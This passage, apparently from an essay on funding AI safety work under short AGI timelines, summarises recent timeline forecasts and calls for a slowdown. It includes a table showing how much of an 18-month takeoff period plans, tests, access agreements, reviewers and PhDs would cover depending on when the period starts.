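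All of this assumes there is time to prepare. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 and thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028. Jurkovic argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during takeoff, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore thinks most people in AI safety who don't do technical work should drop plans that pay off later and try to bring about that slowdown by persuading the companies or the government of California. If a major AI incident happens within six months, Jurkovic would turn to the federal government.

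Jurkovic's advice for technical people is less strict. Outside groups should measure AI progress and how companies use their compute, because a pause would depend on such measurements, and should investigate evidence of danger. Some people should still work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, there will be AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. But these forecasts change too often for a doctoral programme to adjust its length each time. In February 2026, an update to Jurkovic's earlier essay, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for AGI at the end of 2029. In November, another update put it at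 around the end of 2027.

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent in a conversation Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ord rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results soon, according to Wiblin, but he agrees that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages.

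The next table shows how much of an 18-month takeoff would be left when each purchase is ready, if the funder pays for it today. The lead times are rough guesses based on the examples above.

| Purchase and lead time | Period starts now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan, 3 months | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test of success, 6 months | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
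| Access agreement, 9 months | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviewer from a related field, 18 months | 0% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Doctorate, 4 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the four starting dates are equally likely, a test is available for 92 percent of the period on average, a new reviewer for 67 percent and a new PhD graduate for 25 percent. A dollar spent on training a reviewer has to do about 1.4 times as much good per month of use as a dollar spent on a test to be worth as much overall, and a dollar spent on a PhD has to do 3.7 times as much. If only the first two dates are possible, the figure for a reviewer rises to 2.5 and a PhD is useless. A funder who accepts Jurkovic's forecast therefore has no reason to pay for PhDs for this purpose, but can still pay for plans, tests and access.

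Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events can't happen in 2027, or if it assumes they will and has no fallback. A funder could avoid both mistakes by spending most of the early money on the work in the top three rows of the table and a smaller part on training.

The slowdown that Jurkovic wants would also make training more useful. If companies paused for two years before the takeoff period, a reviewer who started training now would be ready for the whole period. People would also need trained reviewers and good tests to decide when it was safe to resume.
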